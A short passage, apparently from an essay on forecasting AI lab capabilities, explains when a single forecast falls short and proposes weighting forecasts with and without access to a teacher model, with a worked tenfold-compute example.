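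A single forecast isn't good enough for ranking labs whose compute differs by a factor of ten or less, for forecasting narrow skills such as competition mathematics, or for predicting the effect of a policy that changes access to chips or teachers. Labs adapt to such policies, so a gain measured before the change may not hold afterwards (the Lucas critique). For these questions, a forecaster should make one forecast with a teacher and one without, then weight them by the chance that the lab keeps its access. In the tenfold example, a gain of 4 leaves the lab 4 points behind the leader, and losing its teacher would leave it 10 behind. With a 70% chance of keeping access, the expected gap is about 6 points, or five months.
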